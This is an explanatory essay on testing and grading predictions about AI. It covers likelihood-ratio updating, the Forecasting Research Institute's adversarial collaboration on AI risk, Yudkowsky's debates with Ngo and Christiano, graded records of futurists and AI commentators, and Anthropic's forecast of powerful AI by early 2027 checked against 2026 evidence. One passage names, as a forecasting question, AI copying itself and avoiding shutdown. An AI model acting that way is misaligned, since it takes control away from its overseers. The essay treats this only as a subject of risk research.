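Someone who had given the worried view a 20% chance had odds of 1 to 4. If testers find something, the odds triple to 3 to 4, a 43% chance. If they find nothing, the ratio is 0.4/0.8, and the original odds halve. The table applies only if one of the two views is right.

| Earlier chance of the worried view | If testers catch a model | If they don't |
|---|---|---|
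| 5% | 14% | 3% |
| 20% | 43% | 11% |
| 50% | 75% | 33% |
| 80% | 92% | 67% |

If the worried view implies a 90% chance of catastrophe and the relaxed one 1%, the onlooker who started out 20% confident in the worried view should raise their forecast of catastrophe from about 19% to 39%. They can do this without waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens, and without either side being certain.

After one observation, the onlookers who started at 5% and 80% are still far apart. Three independent observations of the same strength would multiply the odds by 27 and take even the 5% onlooker to 59%. But three laboratories that test the same model don't provide three independent observations. The method also needs both sides to think of an observation to which they assign different probabilities, and to state those probabilities beforehand.

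### Finding questions that would change a forecast

A conditional tree is a way to find such observations. An interviewer asks an expert how likely the final outcome is, which earlier events would change that estimate, and which still earlier events would change the estimates for those. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters this way, and turned the answers into 75 questions. The final outcome was that AI would help reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100.

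A good question is about an event that would change the forecast a lot and has a fair chance of happening. The value of information measures both together. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, give the example of someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and the chance of a certain event at 20%. If the event happens, their forecast will fall to 6.2%, and otherwise it will rise to 29.7%. Weighted by their chances, the two forecasts still average 25%, as they should.

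Learning the answer would lower this person's expected Brier score from 0.188 to 0.179. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would lower it to zero, so the question provides about 5% of that improvement. This is weak for an event that could cut someone's fear by three quarters, but good by the standards of the field.

McCaslin and colleagues asked eight superforecasters to rate questions on a similar scale, where an oracle would score 100%. The best question, which scored 6.3%, was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and meet an ineffectual response. Another, which scored 3.6%, was whether, by 2030, AI systems would do something like freeze assets affecting at least 1% of a country's population for over a year, or keep at least 5% of voting-age citizens out of a national election. The most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites scored much lower. One on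 human-machine intelligence parity, the subject of the forecast that Narayanan and Kapoor found uninformative, scored 0.14%. Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

These figures are imprecise because they come from eight people answering difficult questions quickly. The raters were fairly sceptical about extinction from AI, and the experts cared more about whether developers could make AI safe. But the comparison suggests that forecasting websites have spent a lot of effort on questions whose answers would hardly change anyone's view of the danger. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) has since invited the public to forecast the chance of extinction with and without each of four of the better events.

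### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The sceptical group was nine superforecasters and two subject experts. The concerned group was 11 experts, whom the institute found through the effective altruism movement and staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. They spent eight weeks reading, writing and holding video calls to understand why they disagreed and to find questions whose answers, mostly due by 2030, would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

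| Median answer | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

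An existential catastrophe here means extinction, or a collapse that lasts at least a million years. The concerned group's forecast fell by five percentage points, but the arguments may not have caused the drop. Three of the six members who lowered their forecasts said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI after the release of GPT-4.

The best near-term question for bringing sceptics and concerned participants closer together was whether METR or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues estimated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical member of each group from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of about 5%.

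Good questions are so scarce for a mathematical reason. People can't expect an answer to move their own forecast in a particular direction, or they would have moved it already. So if both sides think an event equally likely, they should expect the gap between their forecasts to be the same, on average, after they learn the answer. They can expect a question to narrow the gap only if they already make different predictions about it, and these groups expected much the same of the next few years.

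Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the disagreement either, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out less intelligent ones. The concerned group was also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with several steps, whereas the sceptics wanted to see AI do something dangerous first.

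Adversarial collaborations in other fields also leave many people's beliefs unchanged. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported that no one's had, and most of the rest said it was complicated. The participants in the AI project were chosen because they disagreed so strongly, and people with milder opinions might have changed their beliefs more.

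A few years of scored forecasts probably won't settle the argument about catastrophe, because near-term events explain so little of the disagreement. Most of the project's questions will have answers by 2030, and one group may turn out to have been more accurate, but the less accurate forecasters could accept every result and keep most of their original view.

Tetlock, who worked on both projects, had already concluded that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to this subject. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (Tetlock 2022) proposes using reciprocal scoring for explanations too, so that people earn points for predicting which ones other forecasters will find insightful. This could reward fashionable arguments as well as good ones. *The rationale shaped hole at the heart of forecasting* makes the more basic complaint that top forecasters rarely publish a complete argument. It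 considers the adversarial collaboration the best attempt so far.

### Pressing Yudkowsky for predictions

All these methods work only if people say in advance what their theory implies. Otherwise they can decide afterward that it implied whatever happened. In 2021, Ngo and another AI safety researcher, Paul Christiano, pressed Yudkowsky to say what his theory predicted.

Much of Ngo and Yudkowsky's published debate was about expected utility theory, which describes an agent that weighs outcomes by how much it wants them and how likely they are. Yudkowsky thinks powerful AI will behave roughly this way. Ngo asked what the theory had successfully predicted. Yudkowsky answered that people want some things more than others and do what they expect will get them. Ngo thought this was too easy. He said people tend to overrate how well an elegant theory fits what they already know, and that advance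 predictions are almost the only reliable protection against this.

Yudkowsky compared this to complaining that evolutionary psychology predicts only that people enjoy sex. The prediction is obvious, but without evolution there would be no reason for it to be true. He is right that old observations can be evidence, but they favour a theory only over rivals that made them less likely. Ngo also expects people to want things and pursue them. He doubts whether the theory will fit advanced AI, and everyday human behaviour is about equally likely whether it will or not.

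Yudkowsky also had a fair complaint about Christiano's essay *Takeoff Speeds*, which argues that AI will transform the economy before it becomes overwhelmingly powerful. He said that much of the essay explains why its theories needn't fit even the known facts about human evolution, and he doubted that Ngo had held it to the same standard.

Yudkowsky said, "I expect AGI to kill everyone before self-driving cars are commercialized." In November, he called this incautious and suggested replacing "expect" with "would not be the least bit surprised if". Companies now sell driverless taxi rides in American cities, so the original sentence was wrong, but the replacement can't be, because it describes only how surprised he would be. However, he suggested the change before events had tested either version.

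Christiano's essay offered a more precise test by predicting that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, several times the normal rate. In comments that he and Christiano published, Yudkowsky was willing to argue the opposite. He expected growth to stay ordinary until AI suddenly killed everyone, and he would count the AI's consumption of the solar system as the one-year doubling.

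Unlike most people arguing about AI, Yudkowsky and Christiano have named an event they disagree about. But if Yudkowsky is right, nobody will be alive to confirm it. If Christiano is right, Yudkowsky will have been wrong about the path AI takes but can still believe that everyone dies at the end of it. He wrote "SO WHAT. EVERYONE STILL DIES." when he imagined cruder AI doubling the economy over four years.

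In a later published discussion with Yudkowsky and Ajeya Cotra, Christiano also tried a question about history. He asked what Yudkowsky would expect a graph of chess programs' strength over time to look like, and whether neural networks would show up as a jump. Yudkowsky had no strong opinion. Questions like this are a clever test because the answer already exists, but the person may not have seen it.

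Ngo later asked Yudkowsky whether he had made any advance predictions between about 2008 and 2015 of what AI would be able to do before it reached general intelligence. In their published transcript, Yudkowsky replied, "not especially that come to mind", and added that he couldn't get such predictions from his model except in rare flashes. That is consistent with claiming to know only the endpoint, but it also means that his theory had passed few tests on the way there. Another reason for him to keep quiet was that publishing a correct theory of how to build powerful AI would help people build it.

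Yudkowsky had earlier argued that AI could improve very quickly by redesigning itself, but deep learning then improved quickly without redesigning itself. He told Ngo that the argument was still correct but had turned out to be about the wrong subject. Ngo answered that an argument for extinction also has to assume that nothing else will make it irrelevant. This is also a good objection to the prediction that an ice cube in a warm room will melt, because someone may take it out of the room.

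I don't think the transcripts show Yudkowsky choosing his predictions after the fact. He volunteered that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was some evidence for Dario Amodei's view, because Amodei had made something like an advance prediction of it. But Yudkowsky committed to so little that other people can now choose his predictions for him. For example, he suspected that AI trained like GPT-3, without much general intelligence, would be worse at science than a "village idiot". Ngo called this a strong prediction. AI has since solved open problems in mathematics. Critics can say that Yudkowsky badly underestimated this kind of training, and supporters can say that the newer systems have general intelligence after all. He and Ngo never agreed on a test that would distinguish these two explanations.

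## How well old predictions about AI can be graded

In 2021 Ngo and Yudkowsky could still have agreed on a test for the "village idiot" remark, because neither knew how such AI would turn out. People who grade old writing can't agree on a test in advance. They have to decide what a sentence predicted, by when, and how hard that was to foresee, usually already knowing the outcome. Their results can differ widely. Admirers of the inventor Ray Kurzweil credit him with 86% accuracy, while a critic who graded the list cited for that figure got 7%.

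### Three science-fiction writers

In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), Holden Karnofsky took up the economist Tyler Cowen's challenge to assess how well past thinkers predicted the future without just picking those famous for being right. Karnofsky was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy and had argued that AI could make this the most important century for humanity, so he had a stake in the answer. He asked the research firm Arb Research to grade Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because he vaguely remembered people calling them the "Big Three" of science fiction, and did not look for writers with especially good or bad records.

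Arb collected 475 files of books, essays and interviews, about a third of the three men's nonfiction, and ignored their fiction. It looked for predictions with pattern-matching software and by hand, dropped those unrelated to technology, and worked with contractors to score the rest. Most had no clear date, so Arb generally gave them the average time horizon of the same author's dated predictions. This is a sensible guess, but it can determine whether a prediction is scored as right or wrong. If the average is 36 years, an undated prediction from 1964 is due in 2000, and it counts as wrong if the invention arrived in 2007.

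Each prediction got 0 for correctness if it was unambiguously wrong, 1 if it was ambiguous or a near miss, and 2 if it was unambiguously right. It also got a difficulty score from 1 to 5:

| Difficulty | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Most people knew it already |
| 2 | Experts broadly agreed on it |
| 3 | A guess that followed an existing trend |
| 4 | Went further than the trend, or gave surprisingly specific details |
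| 5 | "Prescient", because no trend pointed that way |

Karnofsky looked only at predictions for at least 30 years ahead. His success rates leave out predictions that scored 1 for correctness. The figures in brackets are the success rates if all of those predictions count as wrong.

| Predictions | Asimov | Clarke | Heinlein |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 44% (35%) | 47% (40%) | 32% (28%) |
| About technology itself | 73% (48%) | 51% (43%) | 41% (35%) |
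| Difficulty 4 or 5 | 48% (36%) | 58% (50%) | 6% (6%) |
| Difficult, about technology, and dated | 83% (50%) | 55% (46%) | 0% (0%) |

The ranking of Clarke and Asimov depends on which predictions are counted. Clarke scores higher across all predictions and on the difficult ones, but Asimov scores higher on technology and in the strictest group. Asimov got 11 of 15 settled predictions about technology right, but only 12 of 37 about how it would interact with the economy or culture. His 83% in the strictest group is only five out of six, so one changed verdict could lower it to 67%.

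Karnofsky found Asimov quite impressive, Clarke solid and Heinlein unserious. In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would use their phone screens to study documents and read books. He also expected land vehicles to travel a foot or two above the ground. Many of Clarke's correct predictions were that progress wouldn't be very exciting, and Karnofsky gave those less credit.

The difficulty scores may have been influenced by the scorers' knowledge of which predictions came true. Difficult predictions should fail more often than easy ones, but Clarke got 58% of his difficult predictions right and only 45% of the others, and Asimov also did slightly better on the difficult ones. "Prescient" is an odd word for a failed prediction, so a correct prediction could easily get a higher difficulty score than an equally bold one that failed. However, Heinlein got only one of 17 difficult predictions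 right, so hindsight can't have improved everyone's results.

People also disagreed about what the writers meant. In 1949 Heinlein wrote that interplanetary travel was "waiting at your front door — C.O.D.", and would be yours when you paid for it. Arb took this to mean commercial travel and marked it wrong. One reader thought Heinlein meant only that the technology would be available to anyone, including a government, willing to fund it. Heinlein also predicted that a single electronic "brain" would control all aircraft across a continent. Arb's data first listed this as right. Arb changed it to ambiguous after the same reader complained, though the reader would have marked it wrong.

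A grader who reads only part of an author's work can miss contradictory predictions. Karnofsky was impressed that Heinlein predicted people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold, until he found that Heinlein had predicted elsewhere that medicine would conquer it.

### How strict a grader should be

Dan Luu, a programmer, also graded futurists in 2022, but he chose them from Wikipedia's list and graded their predictions as written. Among those with enough concrete predictions to score, the most accurate was right 10% of the time. The physicist Michio Kaku was right 3% of the time. Kurzweil got four out of 59 right, or 7%, and counting three borderline predictions that Luu had left out as correct would raise this only to seven out of 62. The 86% figure came from Kurzweil's business partner Peter Diamandis, who counted 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially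 correct" because they were a year or two off.

Luu also accused Karnofsky of rounding up. Karnofsky had called Kurzweil's record between "mediocre" and "fine", based partly on Stuart Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020), in which volunteers rated 105 predictions from 1 (true) to 5 (false). Karnofsky reported that 52% were false and that ratings on the false side outnumbered those on the true side by almost three to one. Luu pointed out that both figures pooled all the ratings, and that volunteers had chosen which predictions to rate. If one instead averages each prediction's ratings, only three of the 105 round to "true".

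Luu is right that a share of ratings isn't an accuracy rate. Suppose ten people rate ten predictions, and for each prediction one person says "true" and nine say "false". Then 10% of the ratings are "true", although the group rejected every prediction. But averaging can let one dissenter lower a prediction's grade. If six people say "true" and one says "false", the average is 1.57, which rounds to "weakly true". The same effect helps Kurzweil at the other end of the scale, where the share marked "false" falls from 52% to 30%. The median would be less sensitive to one eccentric volunteer, and Luu accepts that one could argue for it.

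The volunteers agreed only moderately. The standard deviation of their ratings for each prediction averaged 0.97, where the maximum possible was 2. They agreed perfectly on five predictions, all of them false. One was that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images projected into people's eyes.

One of Luu's two criticisms of the Arb results is that some of the predictions Arb marked "unambiguously right" couldn't have been wrong. One was that society "may well" make full use of computers' ability to foster creativity, and another was a string of questions about computers in professional sport. Graders should leave such statements out.

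The other criticism is about near misses, which Luu counts as wrong. This choice can also reverse a ranking. Suppose Ana and Ben each make ten predictions. Ana gets five right and one wrong, with four near misses. Ben gets six right and three wrong, with one near miss. Ana leads by 83% to 67% if the grader drops near misses, but Ben leads by 60% to 50% if the grader counts them as wrong. Arb put near misses and ambiguous predictions in the same category, so nobody can apply Luu's rule to Arb's totals, but the results would lie between the two sets of figures in the table above.

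Karnofsky and Luu had partly different aims. Karnofsky wanted to know whether thoughtful people can say anything useful about the distant future, and a near miss is some evidence that they can. Luu wanted to know whose methods produce predictions that come true. Luu's rule is better for holding people to account, because people who act on a prediction can lose money even if it is nearly right. Publishing both figures would be fairer still.

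A high score does not guarantee insight, however. The economist Bryan Caplan has won 23 out of 23 bets, but Luu notes that he did so mostly by taking the safe side against someone's rash claim. Kurzweil's few correct predictions were also rather safe, such as that no giant economic collapse would end growth, so Luu sees no reason to excuse his misses on the grounds that they were bold.

Overconfidence has to be judged separately from accuracy. About 45% of the forecasts in *The Year 2000*, a book by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, came true. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy read them as expressing 90 to 95% confidence and concluded that they were grossly overconfident. At 90% confidence, their Brier score would be about 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 they would get by assigning 50% to every forecast. Karnofsky still thinks a success rate of 40 to 50% on interesting predictions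 is respectable. Both can be right, since forecasters may notice important possibilities but be far too sure of them.

### Grading a story about the future

In 2021, before ChatGPT was released and before he joined OpenAI, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, an essay describing how AI might develop in each year from 2022 to 2026. In early 2025, Jonny Spicer's *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* picked out the essay's predictions for 2022 to 2024 and graded them on Arb's scale.

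| Verdict | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | All three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 7 | 5 | 7 | 19 |
| Ambiguous or partly right | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Wrong | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Number of predictions | 9 | 10 | 16 | 35 |

The last column corrects two totals that the article misprints. Kokotajlo was fully right on 54% of the predictions, or 73% if one drops the ambiguous and partly right ones, as Karnofsky did. That is impressive for an essay about a field that was about to change so much. Spicer especially admired the prediction that the largest training run by 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. The worst misses were the predictions that hype would begin to fade in 2024 as chatbots ran out of new users, and that many new factories would ease the chip shortage.

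Spicer spent only about an hour on the grading and relied mostly on intuition. Spicer changed some scores after talking with the forecaster Eli Lifland, who later wrote another scenario with Kokotajlo. For the verdict on the training-run prediction, Spicer first cited a model that had used only about a fourteenth of the predicted computing. A reader then pointed to Grok-2, which had used around 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and Spicer corrected the source but kept the verdict, which had been right partly by luck.

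Kokotajlo also wrote the essay as a story about one way things might go. Spicer had to turn sentences such as "The hype is building" into predictions. A storyteller who thinks a detail has a 30% chance of happening may still include it because every alternative seems less likely. If most such details fail to happen, that doesn't show bad judgement.

Arb also multiplies correctness by difficulty to get what it calls a smartness score. Spicer gives Kokotajlo an average of 3.37 and Asimov 2.50, but warns that the comparison is unfair because Asimov was predicting an average of 36 years ahead. Oddly, the formula can reward a risky guess more than a safe one. Correctly repeating what everybody knows scores 2 (2 for correctness × 1 for difficulty). A guess of difficulty 5 scores 10 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, so its average score is higher than 2 if it has more than a 20% chance of being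 right.

Difficulty also depends on whose expectations the grader uses as a baseline. Suppose Ana gets eight out of ten predictions right and Ben gets four out of ten. Well-informed members of the public would have given each of Ana's predictions an 80% chance and each of Ben's a 20% chance. They would have expected eight hits from Ana and two from Ben, so Ben looks more insightful. But if AI researchers would have agreed with the public about Ana's predictions and given each of Ben's a 50% chance, they would have expected five hits from Ben. Ana looks more insightful by that baseline, because she matched it and Ben fell one short.

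Timing is especially important for scenarios such as *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in April 2025 and which follows events closely over a few years. Suppose a scenario predicts three events at 12, 24 and 36 months, and they take 18, 36 and 54 months. A strict grader would give it zero because all three were late. Measuring the pace would show that events moved at two-thirds of the predicted speed, which is more useful to know. A measure of pace can still expose predictions whose dates keep moving back. In 2001, by Luu's reading, Kurzweil expected unlimited life expectancy within ten years. In 2016, he expected it by 2029, 13 years away.

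### Language models as graders

Arb's project took about eight person-weeks, and a language model might reduce that work. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer tested this on a newspaper article by Asimov. OpenAI's GPT-4o found anywhere from six to 17 predictions across runs, even with the settings that should have made it most consistent. A newer model, o1, found between 12 and 17. In a typical run, ten predictions matched Arb's list, and seven of those got the same score. But Spicer had adjusted the instructions several times to bring the model's scores closer to Arb's, so the agreement might be worse on an article not used for tuning.

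The result for Kokotajlo's essay was less encouraging. Spicer had another OpenAI model, o3-mini, grade the predictions for 2022 and 2023 without access to the web. Its correctness scores differed from Spicer's by an average of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 2. Spicer had marked 12 of the 19 predictions right, five ambiguous and two wrong, so marking all 19 right would have given an average difference of only 0.47. The model doesn't seem to have added much, though the comparison is rough because its list of predictions wasn't quite the same.

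Stronger models with web search still disagree. *Beyond Benchmarks*, a 2026 study by the fact-checking company Lenz and university co-authors, asked five leading models to rate 997 user-submitted claims as "True", "Mostly True", "Mixed", "Mostly False" or "False". The models were unanimous on only 37% of the claims, and on 23% at least two models differed by two or more categories. They agreed least on the middle verdicts, where a grader of old predictions would need the most help. They were also highly confident in almost all cases.

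The choice of model could make a commentator look almost twice as accurate. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rated 60% of the claims "True", while Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research rated only 32% "True". Including "Mostly True" narrows the gap to 67% against 60%, so much of the difference between the two models was in how strictly they graded. Luu and Karnofsky also differed on how strict to be.

### Two sceptics, two sets of rules

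*Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* (davegoldblatt, 2026) is the most ambitious automated grading of an AI commentator so far. Published in March 2026, it covers 2,218 claims from the 474 posts Marcus had written on Substack since May 2022. Claude and ChatGPT each analysed the claims in separate pipelines, and a further step reconciled their results. No human checked the verdicts. The analysis found Marcus more right than wrong on checkable claims, and most accurate when making specific technical criticisms.

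Its creator gave more detailed figures in a Hacker News discussion, which frontpage reproduces. Of 120 claims about hallucination (AI making things up), 57% were supported. Of 63 claims about an AI bubble, 41% were contradicted. The evidence went most strongly against the claims that deep learning, the technique behind today's AI, was hitting a wall. Marcus made these claims more often as contradictions accumulated.

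Many of the supported claims are too easy to get right. One commenter in the discussion found "A cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand" among them, along with the statement that an early Google chatbot wasn't sentient. Most AI enthusiasts would agree with both. Others complained that Marcus uses such observations to argue for much larger conclusions, while the dataset scores every claim separately. An argument that used ten true statements about AI's mistakes to support a false prediction that the industry will collapse would score 10 out of 11, even though its conclusion was wrong.

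The claims aren't independent tests either. If Marcus writes in 50 posts that language models make things up, counting that one opinion 50 times makes his record look much more reliable than it is. The weight given to each claim can also determine who scores higher. Suppose Ana and Ben each make 90 small claims about AI's current faults and ten large ones about its future. Ana gets all the small claims right and all the large ones wrong, so she scores 90%. Ben gets 60 small claims and eight large ones right, so he scores 68%. If each group of claims counts for half the score, Ana's score falls to 50% and Ben's rises to 73%.

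Weights may have a milder effect with real forecasters. CXO Advisory describes a study that regraded 68 stock market forecasters, weighting their forecasts by time horizon and specificity. Forecasters moved an average of 4.6 places in the ranking.

The dataset's main scores came from Claude, which stored its verdicts without sources or reasons. When a commenter asked why it had supported a claim that Tesla's product names might cause deaths, davegoldblatt said there was real evidence, such as government investigations, but admitted that the dataset didn't show it. He also had no good answer to the objection that a language model was judging claims about language models. Agreement between Claude and ChatGPT is only limited reassurance, since both may have learned from the same articles. The dataset is also awkward to use in Marcus's defence, because if he is right that language models are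 unreliable, their verdict in his favour is weaker evidence.

Even a careful human would struggle to grade some of Marcus's claims. He had published lists of questions that early GPT models got wrong, and later versions answered most of them correctly. Scott Alexander reports in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* that Marcus agreed any given example was becoming more likely to get a correct answer, but saw no reason to think the underlying problem had gone away. Marcus was right if he was claiming that a particular model failed, but mostly wrong if he was claiming that larger models of the same kind would keep failing on such questions. Claims about the "underlying problem" are hard to grade unless he says what would count as solving it.

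Another well-known sceptic, the writer Ed Zitron, did much worse when graded by a human. Luu, in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* (2026), concluded that Zitron had been wrong on roughly everything. For example, in November 2024 Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and suggested that the big technology companies were forcing AI into their products because they no longer knew how to grow. Meta's revenue grew by 22% in both 2024 and 2025. Luu compares Zitron to Kurzweil because both can move the date when their predictions don't come true, though Zitron keeps predicting that progress will stop and Kurzweil that it will explode.

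These two exercises don't show that Marcus has better judgement than Zitron, because they used different rules. Luu left out claims that nobody could falsify and didn't try to list Zitron's false descriptions of the present. The Marcus dataset included descriptions of the present, and its author thinks Marcus did best on those. Under Luu's rules, Marcus would lose many of his easiest points. Zitron might not gain from the Marcus dataset's rules, though, because Luu quotes him saying in January 2026 that models were basically the same as a year earlier.

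### Rules to set before grading

A fair grader would choose authors by a rule, such as the ten most cited sceptics and the ten most cited optimists, and then grade all their writing from a set period or a random sample of it. The grader should also set rules for whether descriptions of the present count, how to treat claims that can't be wrong, what deadlines to give undated predictions, and how much credit to give a near miss. Since the outcomes are already known, the grader could try these rules on one author, revise them, and then apply them unchanged to everyone else.

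One group of people should interpret a prediction and another should judge whether it came true, as in Lehner and colleagues' method. Hindsight can also make a prediction seem easier or harder than it was, so graders could base its difficulty on surveys and rival forecasts from the year it was made, or have it rated by people who don't know the outcome. Graders should group repeated claims by theme and decide how much each theme counts before they look at the verdicts.

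Language models can help find predictions, but they should have to match human graders on a sample that wasn't used to adjust the models' instructions. Every verdict needs a source that a critic can check. Arb offered readers $5 for each entry they persuaded it to change, which is a cheap way to find mistakes.

Finally, the grader should promise to publish the results under at least two reasonable versions of the rules. If the ranking changes between versions, as it did for Asimov and Clarke, the grader shouldn't name a winner.

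## Testing the dates that Anthropic and OpenAI have announced

Anthropic and OpenAI have both said when they expect AI to do the work of skilled researchers. Anthropic's deadline hasn't passed, so a grader can still choose the grading rules without knowing the result. OpenAI has already declared its first goal met, so a grader can compare the goal it announced with what it later counted as success.

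### How sure was Anthropic?

In the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei wrote that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026", but might take much longer. Anthropic's March 2025 recommendations to the White House for a national AI plan said that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Its blog post about the recommendations cited Amodei's essay but gave a much firmer prediction: "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027".

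In November 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research, compared these wordings in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* The two that say "could" are almost impossible to prove wrong. The one that says "we expect" can be proved wrong, and so can another sentence in the recommendations, "Powerful AI technology will be built during this Administration," which has no hedge and a deadline of January 2029. Greenblatt reads that sentence as a probability of perhaps 80%.

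Greenblatt chose to test the blog post's version. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had confirmed in September 2025 that the company still held a similar view.

### Making the forecast testable

Powerful AI is Anthropic's other name for Amodei's "country of geniuses in a data center". In his essay, these systems can work alone for days or weeks, and a company could run millions of copies, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. Greenblatt translated this into three kinds of work that AI could do with virtually no human help:

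- research and development in AI
- the scientific research that people at any one company could do remotely, in most fields
- the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely

He then settled on a probability of about 50%, because "we expect" sounds like more than 50% and "could" like perhaps 25% or more. He took "early 2027" to mean the first four months of the year but allowed two more months. If AI obviously can't do any of the three kinds of work by the start of July 2027, the forecast is clearly false.

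This rule is generous to Anthropic. If AI can run AI research by then but can't replace most office workers, the forecast won't have come true, but it won't be clearly false either. Greenblatt thought running AI research was the least that Anthropic had predicted, and the easiest of the three to check, at least for people inside the companies.

Greenblatt also published a rival forecast of about 6%. The table shows how each reading would score, using 60% as an example of "more than 50%".

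| Forecast | Brier score if powerful AI arrives in time | Brier score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| "We expect", read as 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Greenblatt's reading, 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Could", read as 25% | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| Greenblatt's own forecast, 6% | 0.88 | 0.004 |

The result would also be evidence about whose view of AI is better, though a miss would be fairly weak evidence. A miss is 94% likely on Greenblatt's view and 50% likely on Anthropic's, a likelihood ratio of 1.9, so someone who had thought the two views equally credible should then give Greenblatt's a probability of 65%. If powerful AI arrives in time, the ratio is 8.3 in Anthropic's favour, and the same person should give Anthropic's view 89%.

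Waiting until July 2027 would also be inconvenient for anyone who needs to prepare for powerful AI, so Greenblatt worked out what should happen during 2026 if Anthropic was right. Anthropic hadn't published milestones for that year, apart from a prediction about code, so he took them from the *AI 2027* scenario, whose account of how AI speeds up its own development seemed close to Amodei's.

The scenario reaches something like powerful AI in September 2027, six months later than Greenblatt needed. He also judged that by October 2025 the real world was about four months behind the scenario. He therefore had to fit 27 months of the scenario into 17, so he shortened the intervals between events to roughly 60% of their length.

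| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | Company engineering tasks that AI usually completes |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | One day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Many months |
| December 2026 | AI does virtually all research engineering | Virtually all |
| *Greenblatt's own forecast for December 2026* | *1.75 times* | *Nearly a day* |

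A speed-up of 3 means AI helps as much as if every engineer worked, thought and talked three times as fast. Task lengths are the time a skilled engineer with no special knowledge of the project would need. AI would take over AI research in February 2027 and become "powerful" in March.

Greenblatt wrote the schedule, and Anthropic never endorsed it. If Anthropic's leaders expected a sudden breakthrough instead of steady acceleration, they could miss every milestone and still be right in March. But the schedule differs so much from Greenblatt's own forecast that a few months of evidence should favour one over the other. In the comments on *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, he said he expected the length of tasks AI can do to double about every five and a half months, while the schedule required it to double in less than one month.

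He said in advance that he would raise his forecast for early 2027 from 6% to about 15% if events were still on schedule in June 2026. If 2026 instead went roughly as he expected, he thought Anthropic should admit that it had been wrong.

### The state of play in December 2026

In the first half of 2026, AI improved faster than Greenblatt had expected. He had relied on METR's time horizon, the length of software task that a model completes half the time. The trend pointed to 16 hours by the end of 2026, or 3 hours for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. The Mythos preview passed 3 hours at the 80% rate in May, and Anthropic's mid-2026 report *When AI builds itself* quotes METR's finding that it managed "at least" 16 hours at the 50% rate.

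METR's own staff were surprised too. In January, Ajeya Cotra guessed that the best model would reach a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, after METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, she called that kind of forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

Greenblatt's estimate of the speed-up also rose sooner than he had forecast. In April, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he estimated a speed-up factor of about 1.75 for Anthropic's research engineers. He had forecast that level for December, and it was almost what the Anthropic schedule required in March.

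But the schedule becomes much steeper after March, and events seem to have fallen behind it by the summer. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate that AI was doubling the speed of coding, and Greenblatt's private estimate that it was speeding up all the work that goes into AI research by a factor of 1.7. The schedule called for a factor of almost 3 in June. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) found that the world was moving at roughly 65% of the speed of *AI 2027*, while Anthropic's date requires about 160%.

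Nobody could check the June milestone properly with METR's tests. Two weeks of work is about 80 hours, and Greenblatt assumed that AI's time horizon on ordinary company tasks is half as long as on METR's. METR would therefore have had to measure a horizon of 160 hours, but it warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that results above 16 hours were unreliable. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error in the recorded human completion times could move even shorter horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so 16 hours could be anything from 7 to 37. However, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

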